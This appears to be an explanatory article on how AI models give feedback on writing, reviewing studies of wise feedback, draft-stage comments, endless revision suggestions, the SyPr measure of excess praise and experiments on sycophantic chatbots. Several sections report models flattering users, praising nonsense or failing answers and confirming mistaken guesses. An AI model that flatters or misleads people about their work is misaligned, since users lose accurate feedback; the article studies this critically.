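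Overstated and understated praise both seem to be a problem. In another study that Corpus and Good cite, children who thought their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance had more depression and lower achievement. The praise may not have been the cause, since unhappy children may also judge praise differently. There is also some evidence that praise leads to negative emotions in adults when the standards it implies don't match their own experience of the task. A user who knows that the cost paragraph is missing may dislike being told that the essay is brilliant.

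The evidence on inflated praise concerns exaggeration, so an AI can still freely praise what works in a draft. Writers need to know which parts work, if only to avoid cutting them. For example, "The second paragraph gives a concrete reason, and I'd keep it" both praises the paragraph and helps with the revision.

### Criticism, a high standard and an assurance

Praise is also a common way to soften criticism. Psychologists have compared it with an alternative called wise feedback, in which the reviewer explains why they are being critical. It has three parts:

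1. The reviewer gives specific criticism that the writer can use.
2. The reviewer explains that the criticism reflects a high standard.
3. The reviewer assures the writer that they can meet that standard.

For the bus essay, the AI might begin by saying that the essay doesn't answer the objection about cost. It could explain that it is pressing the point because a newspaper would expect an answer to the strongest objection. Then it could say that the user has already supported two claims with clear reasons and can do the same for cost once they have the fare figures.

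The idea came from research on trust between white teachers and Black students in the United States. A Black student who gets a page of criticism from a white teacher may wonder whether the teacher is responding to the essay or to a stereotype. Praise may not remove that doubt, because students can take praise for mediocre work as a sign of low expectations.

Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999), in *The Mentor's Dilemma*, tested different ways of giving critical feedback to Black and white undergraduates. The students wrote an essay and came back a week later for the reviewer's comments. Glessmer (2023), summarizing the paper, explains that the researchers attached each student's photograph to the essay so that students knew the reviewer could see their race. All the students got critical comments. Some got nothing else, some also got general praise, and some also got a statement of high standards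 with an assurance that they could meet them.

With criticism alone, Black students were more likely than white students to think that the reviewer was biased. The standards and assurance together removed that difference and raised Black students' motivation, while general praise did much less. In a second experiment, a statement of high standards without the assurance left Black students less motivated than white students. A separate study by Cohen found that the assurance didn't work without the high standards either, perhaps because "you can do better" suggests only that a terrible essay could become a mediocre one. These experiments measured what students thought and felt, not whether they revised their essays.

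Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues tested the idea in real classrooms in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014). In each of two experiments, 22 Black and 22 white seventh graders wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their white teachers commented on the drafts as usual, and the researchers then randomly attached one of two notes to each draft, both in the teacher's handwriting. One note said that the teacher had "very high expectations" and was sure the student could meet them. The other said only that the comments were "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The teachers didn't know which students got which note.

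Students in the first experiment could choose whether to revise. In the second, teachers required students to revise, and the researchers looked at how good the revisions were.

| Result | High-expectations note | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| Black students who revised, first experiment | 64% | 27% |
| White students who revised, first experiment | 82% | 64% |
| Black students' revised score out of 15, second experiment | 11.5 | 9.3 |
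| White students' revised score out of 15, second experiment | 12.1 | 11.6 |

In the second experiment, students of both races who got the high-expectations note also made about twice as many of the corrections their teachers had suggested.

These are large effects for one sentence, but the groups were tiny. If the researchers divided the 22 Black students in the first experiment equally, 7 of 11 revised with one note and 3 of 11 with the other, a difference of four children. The gap looks much wider, at 71% against 17%, when Yeager and colleagues adjust for gender, teacher and first-draft score. The note had a statistically significant effect on revision and essay scores only for Black students. But white students' results moved in the same direction, and neither experiment found a significant difference between its effects on the two groups. The experiments are therefore too small to show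 whether the note helps only people with a reason to distrust their teacher.

A later follow-up reported that Black students who had received the note had fewer discipline incidents the following year and were more likely to enrol in college more than five years later, according to the University of Texas at Austin. The Society for Research in Child Development describes it as a pilot experiment with 88 students, the same number as in the two classroom experiments combined. Results this striking from so few students need to be tested in a much larger study.

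A conceptual replication, which tested the same idea at a university, did not reproduce the effect. In *Wise feedback and trust in higher education*, Troy and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 94 American undergraduates a similar message or a control message. The students already trusted their instructors and university, and continued to do so whichever message they got. That fits the theory, since the message had little mistrust to remove, but it would also be expected if the original effect was smaller than it looked. Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, are much more optimistic and have built a training course for teachers around the method. Their largest pilot began with 36 teachers and measured the teachers' own understanding and confidence, so it doesn't show whether students' work improved.

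None of these experiments involved AI. Users may distrust an AI's criticism for different reasons, or may not care about the expectations it expresses. These effect sizes are therefore a weaker reason to use wise feedback with AI than the fact that the method keeps encouragement separate from the grade.

### Confidence in the writer and claims about the draft

In the second classroom experiment, first drafts averaged 7.6 out of 15. Teachers recorded those scores before the researchers attached the notes, so a student could get half marks and a note saying that the teacher knew they could reach a high standard. The note didn't contradict the score, because it described what the student could do next. The teachers still didn't know which note each student had received when they graded the revisions, so a note could raise the final score only by getting the student to write a better essay.

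When an AI tells a user "You can get this to a standard a newspaper would print," it is making a prediction that depends on what the user does next. "A newspaper would print this" is a claim about the essay, which an editor could check now by reading the draft. Phrases such as "You're nearly there" and "This has real potential" don't make clear which is meant. The AI may mean that the user is capable of finishing, while the user hears that the essay is almost finished.

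Predictions about the writer can be inflated too. Yeager and colleagues included only students with B and C averages, because they thought that students with Ds and Fs would find the note insincere and that students with As might see little left to improve. Glessmer draws a similar lesson and advises against adding a generic paragraph of assurance to all feedback. Users learn nothing from "I know you can do this" if everyone gets it. A teacher has months of a student's work to go on, but an AI may have only four paragraphs. It can still point to something in them, such as two well-supported claims.

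Sometimes the AI has good reason to be confident in the writer but not in the essay. If the city has no way to replace the fare income, revision won't make the central argument work. The AI can say so and still point out that someone who organises reasons this clearly could write a good essay on cheaper fares for people with low incomes.

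## Do AI models change their comments as a draft nears completion?

In one university writing course, the teacher mostly praised final drafts, while six AI models reading the same paragraphs kept asking for changes. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, using FEEDTYPE, a dataset they released in September 2026. It contains 1,966 paragraphs from first-year courses in composition, fiction and English as a second language, each with exactly one teacher comment.

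They sorted the comments into seven types by main focus. For the bus essay, the types might look like this:

- Task requirements: "An opinion piece has to answer the other side."
- Concepts: "A subsidy is public money that keeps a price low."
- Elaboration: "Say more about who would ride the bus if it were free."
- Clarification: "Free for whom?"
- Mistakes: "This sentence has no verb."
- Praise: "The opening works well."
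- Other: anything else, or several types at once.

A Gemini model did most of the sorting. On a test set, it agreed with human labellers about as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

The six models were Gemini 2 Flash, Google's teaching model LearnLM, Qwen2.5-70B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Mistral. Each received the whole essay, the paragraph to comment on, the assignment's rubric, the stage of the draft and, for later drafts, the earlier feedback. One prompt gave only this material, a second added definitions of the seven types, and a third added examples too. For five of the six models, both longer prompts produced a mix of comments less like the teachers' than the basic prompt did.

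### How the comments changed between drafts

Almousa and colleagues compared stages only in the composition course, which one instructor taught to two classes. They used Fisher's exact test to check whether each type of comment became more or less common from one stage to the next.

The test works on four counts. Suppose a reviewer makes ten comments on first drafts, two of them praise, and ten on final drafts, seven of them praise. That makes nine praise comments out of 20. If the stage made no difference, the nine would be scattered at random, and the chance of exactly k landing on final drafts would be:

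P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the chances of every split at least as uneven as seven to two gives p ≈ 0.07. With so few comments, even this jump would not be significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

The table gives the percentage of comments of each main type on initial drafts, revisions and final drafts, using the basic prompt.

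| Focus | Teacher | Gemini | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 29.3 → 17.2 → 6.5 | 10.2 → 14.3 → 7.1 | 2.2 → 10.2 → 5.1 |
| Elaboration | 23.8 → 7.5 → 1.1 | 53.3 → 65.3 → 47.5 | 11.0 → 33.6 → 14.1 |
| Clarification | 8.3 → 13.4 → 3.2 | 9.4 → 8.6 → 11.1 | 46.9 → 30.3 → 42.4 |
| Mistakes | 10.7 → 23.8 → 3.2 | 27.1 → 11.8 → 34.3 | 39.8 → 25.4 → 38.4 |
| Praise | 26.9 → 38.1 → 84.9 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 → 0 |

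The teacher first commented on what the assignment required and what the essay lacked, then commented more on mistakes in the revision, and had little left to correct by the end. All five types of comment in the table changed significantly from each draft to the next.

On final drafts, none of the six models wrote a single comment focused on praise, and nearly half of Gemini's comments still asked the student to add something. These models made the opposite mistake to the teachers Sommers studied, who treated first drafts as if they were finished.

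Six of Mistral-24B's seven significant changes and three of Gemini's four went in the opposite direction from the teacher's. Both models commented more on mistakes when the teacher commented less, and less when the teacher commented more. Their comments on final drafts were much like their comments on first drafts. Mistral-24B still came closest to the teacher by the study's own measure, with significant changes in three types at both transitions, because the measure doesn't take direction into account.

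The teacher also responded to quality. Praise made up 42% of the comments on essays with grades at or above the median and 27% of the comments on the rest. No model changed more than one type of comment significantly between the two groups.

### Why the models never praised

The prompt explains part of the gap. It required each model to find the most important focus in the paragraph and write one short "constructive" comment. A model that followed these instructions could not leave a paragraph without a comment, and it could hardly reply "Nice", which was the teacher's whole comment on one final paragraph.

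The labelling rules also hid some praise, because they classified any comment that mixed praise with a correction by the correction alone. Mistral-24B told one student that their repetition was effective but that they should vary their sentences, and this counted as a comment on mistakes. The models therefore gave more praise than the zeros show. The same rule applied to the teacher, though, so the 84.9% of the teacher's final comments that were labelled as praise contained no request. When the prompt listed praise as an option, Gemini still never made it the focus of a comment.

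The composition data also include far fewer paragraphs from final drafts (99, from 23 essays) than from first drafts (490). Students had to hand in only a first draft, so those who kept revising had chosen to. Median grades ranged from 73 to 83 on first drafts and from 85 to 93 on final drafts. Some of the extra praise probably reflects better essays and keener students.

The significance tests also need caution, because Almousa and colleagues ran 98 of them (seven comment types, two transitions and seven commenters) without correcting for that number. Even if nothing had changed, up to about five could have come out significant by chance. Some of the p-values for Llama and LearnLM don't fit the percentages printed beside them, so those two models' counts of significant changes are unreliable. These problems don't undermine the main result for the teacher, because chance can't plausibly explain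 a rise in praise from 38.1% to 84.9%. A bigger limitation is that all six models are old or small by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Is the teacher the right example to follow?

The study measures how closely models resemble one teacher, but it didn't test whether that teacher's comments helped anyone write better. "Nice" gives a student very little information, and a student with another essay due next month might have learned more from one remark about a habit to change. The teacher may also have wanted to be kind at the end of a long assignment, or assumed that nobody would read detailed comments on finished work.

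An AI that copied the percentages would do harm. Suppose the user labels the bus essay "final draft" but it still has no paragraph on cost. An AI trained to praise 85% of final drafts would probably praise this one, and the user would send it to the newspaper. The label reflects the user's plans for the essay, which may have little to do with its condition.

The teacher's willingness to stop asking for more seems worth copying. The teacher was grading the essay against a standard and could decide that a paragraph needed no more work. A model can do the same only if its instructions allow that judgment and it can correctly identify when a paragraph is finished.

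### Watching the essay being written

A model can learn very little about how far the work has come from a label such as "final draft". A recording of the writing process would show much more, including whether the writer is still moving paragraphs around or only changing commas. Researchers have tried giving models such recordings, an approach they call process-aware feedback.

One system saves what the writer has typed whenever they press backspace, and takes a snapshot of the whole text every three minutes. After 20 minutes, a Gemini model receives the finished essay and this history, and comments first on the essay and then on how the student wrote it. All three studies of the system involved undergraduates who were not native speakers of English.

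Zafar, Yousaf and Minhas (2025), in *Can You See Me Think?*, had the model assess the same 52 essays with and without the history. The model never mentioned revision when it saw only the finished text. With the history, it mentioned revision in 12 of the 52 assessments, even in the part about the essay itself. This is a modest change, given that the prompt with the history also included an instruction to consider how the student had revised.

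The scores for argument, language and engagement with the question barely changed. Only the score for organisation changed significantly, but the paper defines the difference in two opposite ways, so it isn't clear whether the score rose or fell. Zafar and colleagues interpret it as a rise and suggest that the model was rewarding structural progress. That would be a problem because the scores were meant to depend on the finished essay alone, and counting its history is another way of letting effort raise the grade.

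In a larger survey in *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, Zafar and Yousaf (2026) asked 43 students to rate the feedback after writing an essay, and 86% agreed that it was helpful for improving their writing. The survey had no comparison group, so the same students might have been equally pleased with comments on the finished text. Nearly half asked for more concrete help, such as examples or suggested replacements.

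Of the 43 students, 95.3% agreed that the system had found the places where they revised or hesitated, but only 74.4% agreed that its analysis matched what they had been thinking. The model interpreted one student's backspacing as self-doubt, when the student had been typing fast and fixing spelling. It took another student's lack of revision near the end as a sign of stronger focus, but that student had run out of time.

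These mistakes are hard to avoid because the recording doesn't show why the user made a change. Suppose the user with the bus essay types a sentence about cost, deletes it and types another. They may have misspelt "subsidy", found a better phrase or realised that they don't know the figures. Only the last matters for the argument, but the keystrokes could look the same in all three cases. In the 2025 study, the model's comments on the writing process mentioned uncertainty for 46 of the 52 essays. Perhaps nearly every student was uncertain, but a model that interprets most deletions as doubt would produce the same result.

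The same ambiguity makes it hard to judge how close a draft is to completion. A writer who has stopped changing the text may have finished the essay, or may be tired, stuck or short of time.

Seeing a draft's history can also lead a model to judge it by faults the writer has already fixed. In an earlier pilot, *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, Zafar, Minhas and colleagues (2025) surveyed 18 students, and ten raised concerns about accuracy or fairness, such as criticism of errors they had already corrected. In the 2026 survey, only two of the 43 students complained about this. A chat creates the same risk without any keystroke recording, since the earlier drafts are often still in the conversation. If the user has added a missing paragraph on cost, the model shouldn't mark down the new draft because the last one lacked it.

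### The reviewer that always finds something

If a reviewer suggests improvements to every draft, getting more suggestions doesn't help the writer much in telling whether the work is finished, even if each suggestion is reasonable.

Suppose half the drafts that users submit are ready, and an AI suggests changes to 98% of the unready drafts and 95% of the ready ones. For a user who has just received a suggestion, the chance that the draft is ready is:

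(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.49

It was 0.50 before they asked. If the AI suggested changes to only 20% of ready drafts, the same calculation would give about 0.17, and a reply with no suggestions would be strong evidence that the draft was ready.

Older models did badly on a direct test. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) took 326 short stories and made three damaged versions of each, by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences or translating the story back and forth until errors appeared. Eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, were told to reply that the text was "perfect as-is" if they found no problems. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, but the Gemini and Gemma models gave this reply only 3% to 7% of the time, and they were right in about half of those cases. GPT-3.5 gave it 43% of the time and was right in 29% of those cases, barely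 better than the 25% expected by chance.

The models' suggestions were also less useful when the story was undamaged, perhaps because they had to look harder for something to say. People commenting on the same stories were more likely than the models to say there were no issues. But people often disagreed about which stories were perfect, and some undamaged stories may have needed work, so Rashkin and colleagues didn't have a clean set of finished stories. It may be impossible to make one.

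Newer models still have trouble with clean text. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, tested models including DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 on correcting Chinese professional writing. The share of corrections that were right fell as the paragraphs got cleaner, partly because cleaner paragraphs have fewer errors to fix. If a model makes two needless changes to every paragraph, 75% of its changes are right in a paragraph where it also fixes six real errors, and none are right in a paragraph without errors. Letting the models look up evidence before correcting helped, raising the share that were right from about 45% to 65% for Kimi-K2.5. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) notes that researchers recognised this tendency early, and in September 2026 they were still working on prompts to restrain it. Models also make needless edits to code that is already correct.

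Training may strengthen the habit. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to comment on stories by rewarding feedback according to this formula:

reward = (priority + specificity + actionability) / 3

Priority means addressing the biggest problem, specificity means fitting this particular story, and actionability means that following the advice would improve it. Human raters found the trained model's feedback more constructive than the untrained model's, and it probably is for a first draft. But the formula leaves out a fourth criterion from Rashkin and colleagues, whether positive comments are appropriate, because Stahl and colleagues could assess it on only one of their three collections of stories. The prompt still allowed the model to reply that the text was perfect, but that reply contains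 no advice, so it would probably score low on actionability even when it was true.

Some evidence suggests that models can stop making changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each. With randomness set to zero, the first revision changed about 6% of the text on average, and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default randomness setting, 94% did so within the ten rounds.

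But these abstracts had already appeared in the conference proceedings, so they were good enough for their purpose before GPT-5.5 revised them. It still kept revising until they matched its own preferred style. That style may well be an improvement, since a Gemini model chose the final versions as best in all ten cases it judged. But the prompt also told GPT-5.5 to keep every claim and result. Under the same instruction, it could revise the bus essay until it had no more changes to make, and the essay could still leave out the cost of free buses.

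Other models don't even settle on a style. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o, repeatedly revised a set of instructions to improve them. About 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, even though there was no evidence that the previous version was failing.

Developers often decide in advance when revision will stop. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes systems in which one model writes, another criticises, and both stop after a fixed number of rounds, whatever state the text is in. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) uses a prompt that demands exactly three flaws, to prevent empty critiques. That may be sensible for a bad draft, but a person who used the prompt on a finished essay would also get three flaws, and three more after fixing those.

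A rising score is also an unreliable signal. In *The Brand War* (2026), 19 students could resubmit a piece of writing to GPT-4.1 for new comments and a score. The average score rose from about 66 on the first attempt to about 80 on the last, but only three students made that many attempts. On average, students gained 3.7 points between their own first and last attempts. A few scores fell slightly between nearly identical drafts, probably because the scoring varied. A student who kept revising until the score stopped changing could be responding to noise.

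## Do AI models praise work more than it deserves?

Many AI comments compliment the work before asking for a change, as in "Great start! Now add a paragraph on cost." Whether the compliment is excessive depends on how good the start was. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SyPr, a measure of that excess.

For the SyPr score, a statement counts as praise if it positively evaluates the user or something the user has done. "That's a strong argument" counts, and so does "That's correct", though only weakly. "Keep trying" doesn't count because it makes no claim about quality, so an AI can be encouraging and still score zero.

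### Calculating excess praise

SyPr compares the praise in a reply with the praise the situation warrants. GPT-5.4 goes through the reply sentence by sentence, picks out any praise and rates its strength from 0 to 1. The sum of these ratings is the observed praise, P.

Warranted praise, W, depends on how far the work exceeds what one would expect from this user:

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (V − E))

V is the quality of the contribution and E is the quality expected from the user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Warranted praise therefore rises as the work exceeds expectations, but never passes the ceiling α. β₀ helps set how much praise is due when the work is exactly as good as expected, and β₁ controls how quickly it changes from there.

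The excess is the observed praise beyond the warranted amount:

X = max(0, P − W)

A reply with too little praise scores zero, so SyPr can't detect a reviewer who is too cold. Vennemeyer and colleagues calculate excess praise separately for the person, the process and the outcome, then use a weighted sum of the three as the final score.

Suppose an AI tells the user with the bus essay "The opening claim is clear" (strength 0.3) and "This is a really insightful argument" (strength 0.7). Both sentences praise the outcome. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with α = 2, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 4.

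| | Written by a 12-year-old | Written by a transport economist |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the essay, V | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected quality, E | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Warranted praise, W | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Observed praise, P | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Excess, X | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The same reply to the same essay is about right for the child but far too generous for the economist. Without the second compliment, the excess praise would be zero for the child and 0.16 for the economist.

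Two of the researchers read 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and marked whether the praise was excessive. They fitted the formula's values to some of these judgements and tested it on the rest. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen reply with excessive praise scores higher than a randomly chosen reply without it. Guessing gives 0.5. SyPr reached 0.919, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.700 when it read the whole conversation and rated the flattery from 1 to 5.

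Most of that improvement came from adding up the praise, which gave 0.851 without any information about the user or the quality of the work. Accounting for quality raised the figure to 0.863, and including expected ability raised it to 0.919. SyPr also did fairly well against the judgements of two outside teachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, scoring 0.843 to the GPT-5.4 judge's 0.699. The teachers agreed only moderately with each other, so no measure could have matched them both perfectly.

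### Where models overpraise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested four models on 13,200 artificial conversations, with users ranging from a five-year-old to a professor. The users answered arithmetic, chemistry and economics questions, argued about moral dilemmas, or presented a statement they considered profound. SyPr flagged excess praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

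The rates behind these averages vary widely by subject. On moral reasoning, SyPr flagged 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies, 41.9% of Claude's and 67.7% of DeepSeek's. On economics, it flagged 1.3% of Claude's, and the human annotators found no excess praise in the GPT-5.4 replies they read. The economics questions were multiple-choice, with one correct answer, whereas a moral argument, like the bus essay, can be good in many ways and to many degrees.

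The supposedly profound statements came from programs that generate impressive-sounding nonsense. In one conversation, a teacher offered "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude replied that the sentence had a "poetic, contemplative quality".

The models overpraised insight most. Depending on the model, between 19.5% and 44.0% of replies mainly praised the depth, originality or nuance of what the user had said, and SyPr flagged most of these. Praise for completing a task successfully was also common, but it was excessive in only 4% to 5% of all replies. Being called "insightful" therefore probably deserves more suspicion than being called "correct". But the models may have used words like "insightful" more in subjects without right answers, so the wording may matter less than the subject.

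The models gave excess praise more often when the user asked for their opinion. The test added "What do you think?" to the user's message, which is much like asking "Is this good?" The share of replies with excess praise rose from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen, from 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude. It rose for GPT-5.4 too, but the published figures for the two halves of its test don't average to its overall rate, so at least one of those three figures must be wrong.

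Small differences between models mean little here, since the human annotators and SyPr ranked GPT-5.4 and Claude in opposite orders. The annotators found excess praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude's. They also flagged 29.6% of Claude's replies on moral reasoning, while SyPr flagged 41.9%. But the gap between moral reasoning and economics is large by either method.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also sorted the conversations into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while average observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The other three models showed a similarly narrow range. Some of the excess came from contributions that deserved almost no praise but still got some.

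The high end of the range is less informative. Each sentence adds at most 1 to the total, so a reply would need at least nine glowing sentences to reach 8.12, and few users would want that. The fitting method penalised the formula for setting warranted praise too low when annotators had found the praise acceptable, but not for setting it too high. The 200-fold range therefore partly reflects the formula. GPT-5.4 gave about four times as much praise in the highest group as in the lowest, but it gave too much to weak work.

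### Should the writer's ability count?

One objection to SyPr is that the writer's ability shouldn't affect a judgement of the work. "This is a strong argument" is a claim about the argument, and its truth doesn't depend on whether a child or an economist wrote the argument. A newspaper editor deciding whether to print the bus essay has no reason to adjust for the writer's age. Most of the excess praise in these tests was of this kind, about the user's answer or argument.

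The fitted formula uses only the gap between quality and expectation, so a wrong answer can earn nearly as much praise as a right one. Suppose a chemistry professor with an expected score of 0.96 answers a question correctly, and a five-year-old with an expected score of 0 gets it wrong. The gaps are 0.04 and 0, so the formula gives outcome praise of 0.76 for the professor and 0.67 for the child. Praising the child for trying may be kind, but saying "Good answer" would be false.

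The main evidence for including expected ability is that it makes SyPr agree better with people's judgements. But those judgements show how people react to praise, which may depend on something other than its accuracy. The two outside teachers also had written instructions that the same praise could be appropriate or excessive depending on the user, so their agreement with SyPr is weak evidence for that assumption.

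Adjusting praise to expectations could also do harm. Under the formula, the less an AI expects of someone, the more praise their work warrants. Some users would recognise the low expectations behind the praise, as students did in the research on wise feedback. An AI would also usually have to guess the user's ability from clues such as their job or spelling, and if it guessed too low, it could compliment a capable writer who needs criticism.

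An AI can still use a writer's expected ability to choose which true things to mention. It might tell a 12-year-old that giving a reason for each claim is a real strength, but an economist would find that obvious. It should tell both that the essay isn't ready for the newspaper until it deals with cost.

### Praise for failing answers

Models also praise real students' failing answers more often than an instructor does. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analysed JorGPT, a dataset of 3,041 answers that 79 computer science students at a Spanish university gave in regular assessments. An instructor graded each answer from 0 to 10 and wrote a comment. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-Flash (a July 2025 version) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the same, using the instructor's ideal answer as a guide.

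The table shows the comments on answers that the instructor graded 0 to 2.

| | Instructor | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Comments pointing out a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Comments suggesting an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Average tone, from −1 to +1 | −0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |

The models' feedback tended to focus on what an answer had left out, while the instructor's was more likely to focus on what the student had misunderstood. If a student thinks a software container is a kind of virtual machine, advice to "add more detail" will make the answer longer without correcting the mistake.

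The models' tone became less positive for weak answers, since the models averaged 0.37 to 0.40 across all grades, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as uniformly positive. It never turned negative, unlike the instructor's.

83.5% of DeepSeek's comments contained praise, compared with 63.7% of the instructor's, but its grades averaged 0.55 points lower than the instructor's. A student who read only DeepSeek's comments could easily expect a better grade than it gave.

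The method for classifying the comments was crude. A program counted a comment as praise if it contained phrases such as "you cover" or "correctly", and as pointing out a misconception if it contained "confus" or "incorrect". "You haven't correctly explained testing" could therefore count as praise, and "A container isn't a virtual machine" might not count as pointing out a misconception. Another program scored tone using a list of positive and negative words, so it could treat "error" as negative in a comment about error handling.

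Zhao and colleagues checked a sample of the classifications by hand, and the gaps are large enough that they are probably at least partly real. Length may explain part of the gap in misconceptions, because the instructor's comments averaged 59 words and the models' averaged 23 to 28. It can't explain the gap in praise, because the instructor praised less despite writing longer comments.

Grouping the answers by the instructor's grade also favours the instructor, whose comments naturally fit those grades. Qwen's grades averaged 1.28 points higher, so it may have considered some of the answers it praised mediocre rather than terrible. Even an answer worth 2 out of 10 usually gets something right, and a reviewer can fairly say so. The models praised failing answers more often than the instructor did, but the study doesn't show how much of that praise was false.

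The models' detailed scores also told students less than they seemed to. Each model gave separate scores for coverage and accuracy, reasoning, and terminology, but these rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score could be predicted perfectly from another. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor:

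VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Qwen's coverage score had a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 44.6, which means the other two scores predicted about 98% of its variation (R² ≈ 0.98). Students would have learned almost as much from a single overall score.

Scores that move together could hide a contrast the writer needs to see. The bus essay gives clear reasons but ignores the main objection, and a model might give it 6 out of 10 both for its reasons and for its handling of objections. Some overlap is natural, because students who know more usually explain better. The instructor gave only an overall grade, so nobody can tell from these data whether a person would have separated the scores more clearly.

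### Why another study found almost no praise

In the FEEDTYPE study, by contrast, Almousa and colleagues found almost no praise in models' comments, but they labelled only each comment's main focus, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted praise anywhere in a comment. The FEEDTYPE paper prints four models' comments on one student paragraph. Three of the four open with a compliment, but none was labelled as praise.

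The two results are therefore consistent, although they come from different models and tasks. A model may routinely give a compliment and then ask for a change. The compliment can make a failing draft sound better than it is, and the request can make a finished draft sound worse.

Newer models' feedback still includes many requests for changes. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared comments on school essays from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with comments from 61 American teachers. Each comment could have several labels, so one could count as both praise and a request. Direct corrections appeared in 56% of the models' comments and 25% of the teachers', while commands appeared in 73% and 47%, respectively.

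Tan and colleagues also trained two small models on the teachers' comments. The trained models overused praise and questions, and about a quarter of their comments were inaccurate or irrelevant. They had copied the teachers' habits without learning when those habits suited a particular essay.

### What flattering feedback does to users

Excess praise matters most if it changes what people believe or do. The experiments closest to this question mostly test a related kind of sycophancy, agreement with users' mistaken ideas.

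Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, with a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but the researchers told one to support the student's ideas whether or not they were right. The other got no such instruction and usually corrected mistakes.

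Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and about 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement. Students relied on both chatbots about equally often, but the sycophantic one more often led them to follow bad advice.

Seventeen of the 24 students didn't identify any difference related to sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. One student blamed their poor results with the sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

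The experiment doesn't show that compliments caused the harm, because the sycophantic chatbot also gave less accurate answers to questions based on a misconception. The corrective chatbot told students what was wrong, but it may have been just as friendly. In the researchers' illustration, it replies "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions".

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a subtler form of agreement, in which the AI says nothing false but shows users only examples that fit what they already think. In a version of a classic puzzle, 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people who try such puzzles guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers going up by two". After each guess, a GPT-5.1 chatbot gave another example, and participants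 rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Version of the chatbot | Next example | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Left to GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |
| Confirming | Fits the user's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% |
| Agreeable | Left to GPT-5.1, with enthusiastic approval | 11.8% |
| Disconfirming | Breaks the user's guess, such as 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% |
| Random | Random even numbers | 29.5% |

People using the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average between the first and third rounds, although almost all were wrong. Among people given random examples, confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people in that group left before giving a final rating, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

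Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to a perfectly rational user. Suppose the user has a degree of belief p(h) in each possible rule h, chooses a guess according to those beliefs, and gets an example that the chatbot picked to fit the guess. If the user mistakenly thinks the example came from the true rule, then averaging over all the possible guesses and examples gives:

average of p(h | example) = p(h)

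On average, the user's beliefs don't move towards the truth, because the examples came from those beliefs. But an individual user who keeps seeing examples that fit one guess becomes more and more certain of it.

The agreeable chatbot, which was told to make users feel intelligent and correct, is the closest to ordinary flattery. Its users found the rule slightly more often than users of the default chatbot. In this task, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the compliments. The puzzle was short and had little at stake, so people may be more careful with work they care about.

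A similar selection could affect the bus essay. If the user believes that free buses always attract more passengers, an AI could reply with three cities where they did. All three could be true, and the user would feel more confident without having looked for a city where ridership didn't rise. Asking for a counterexample would test the claim better than asking whether the AI agrees.

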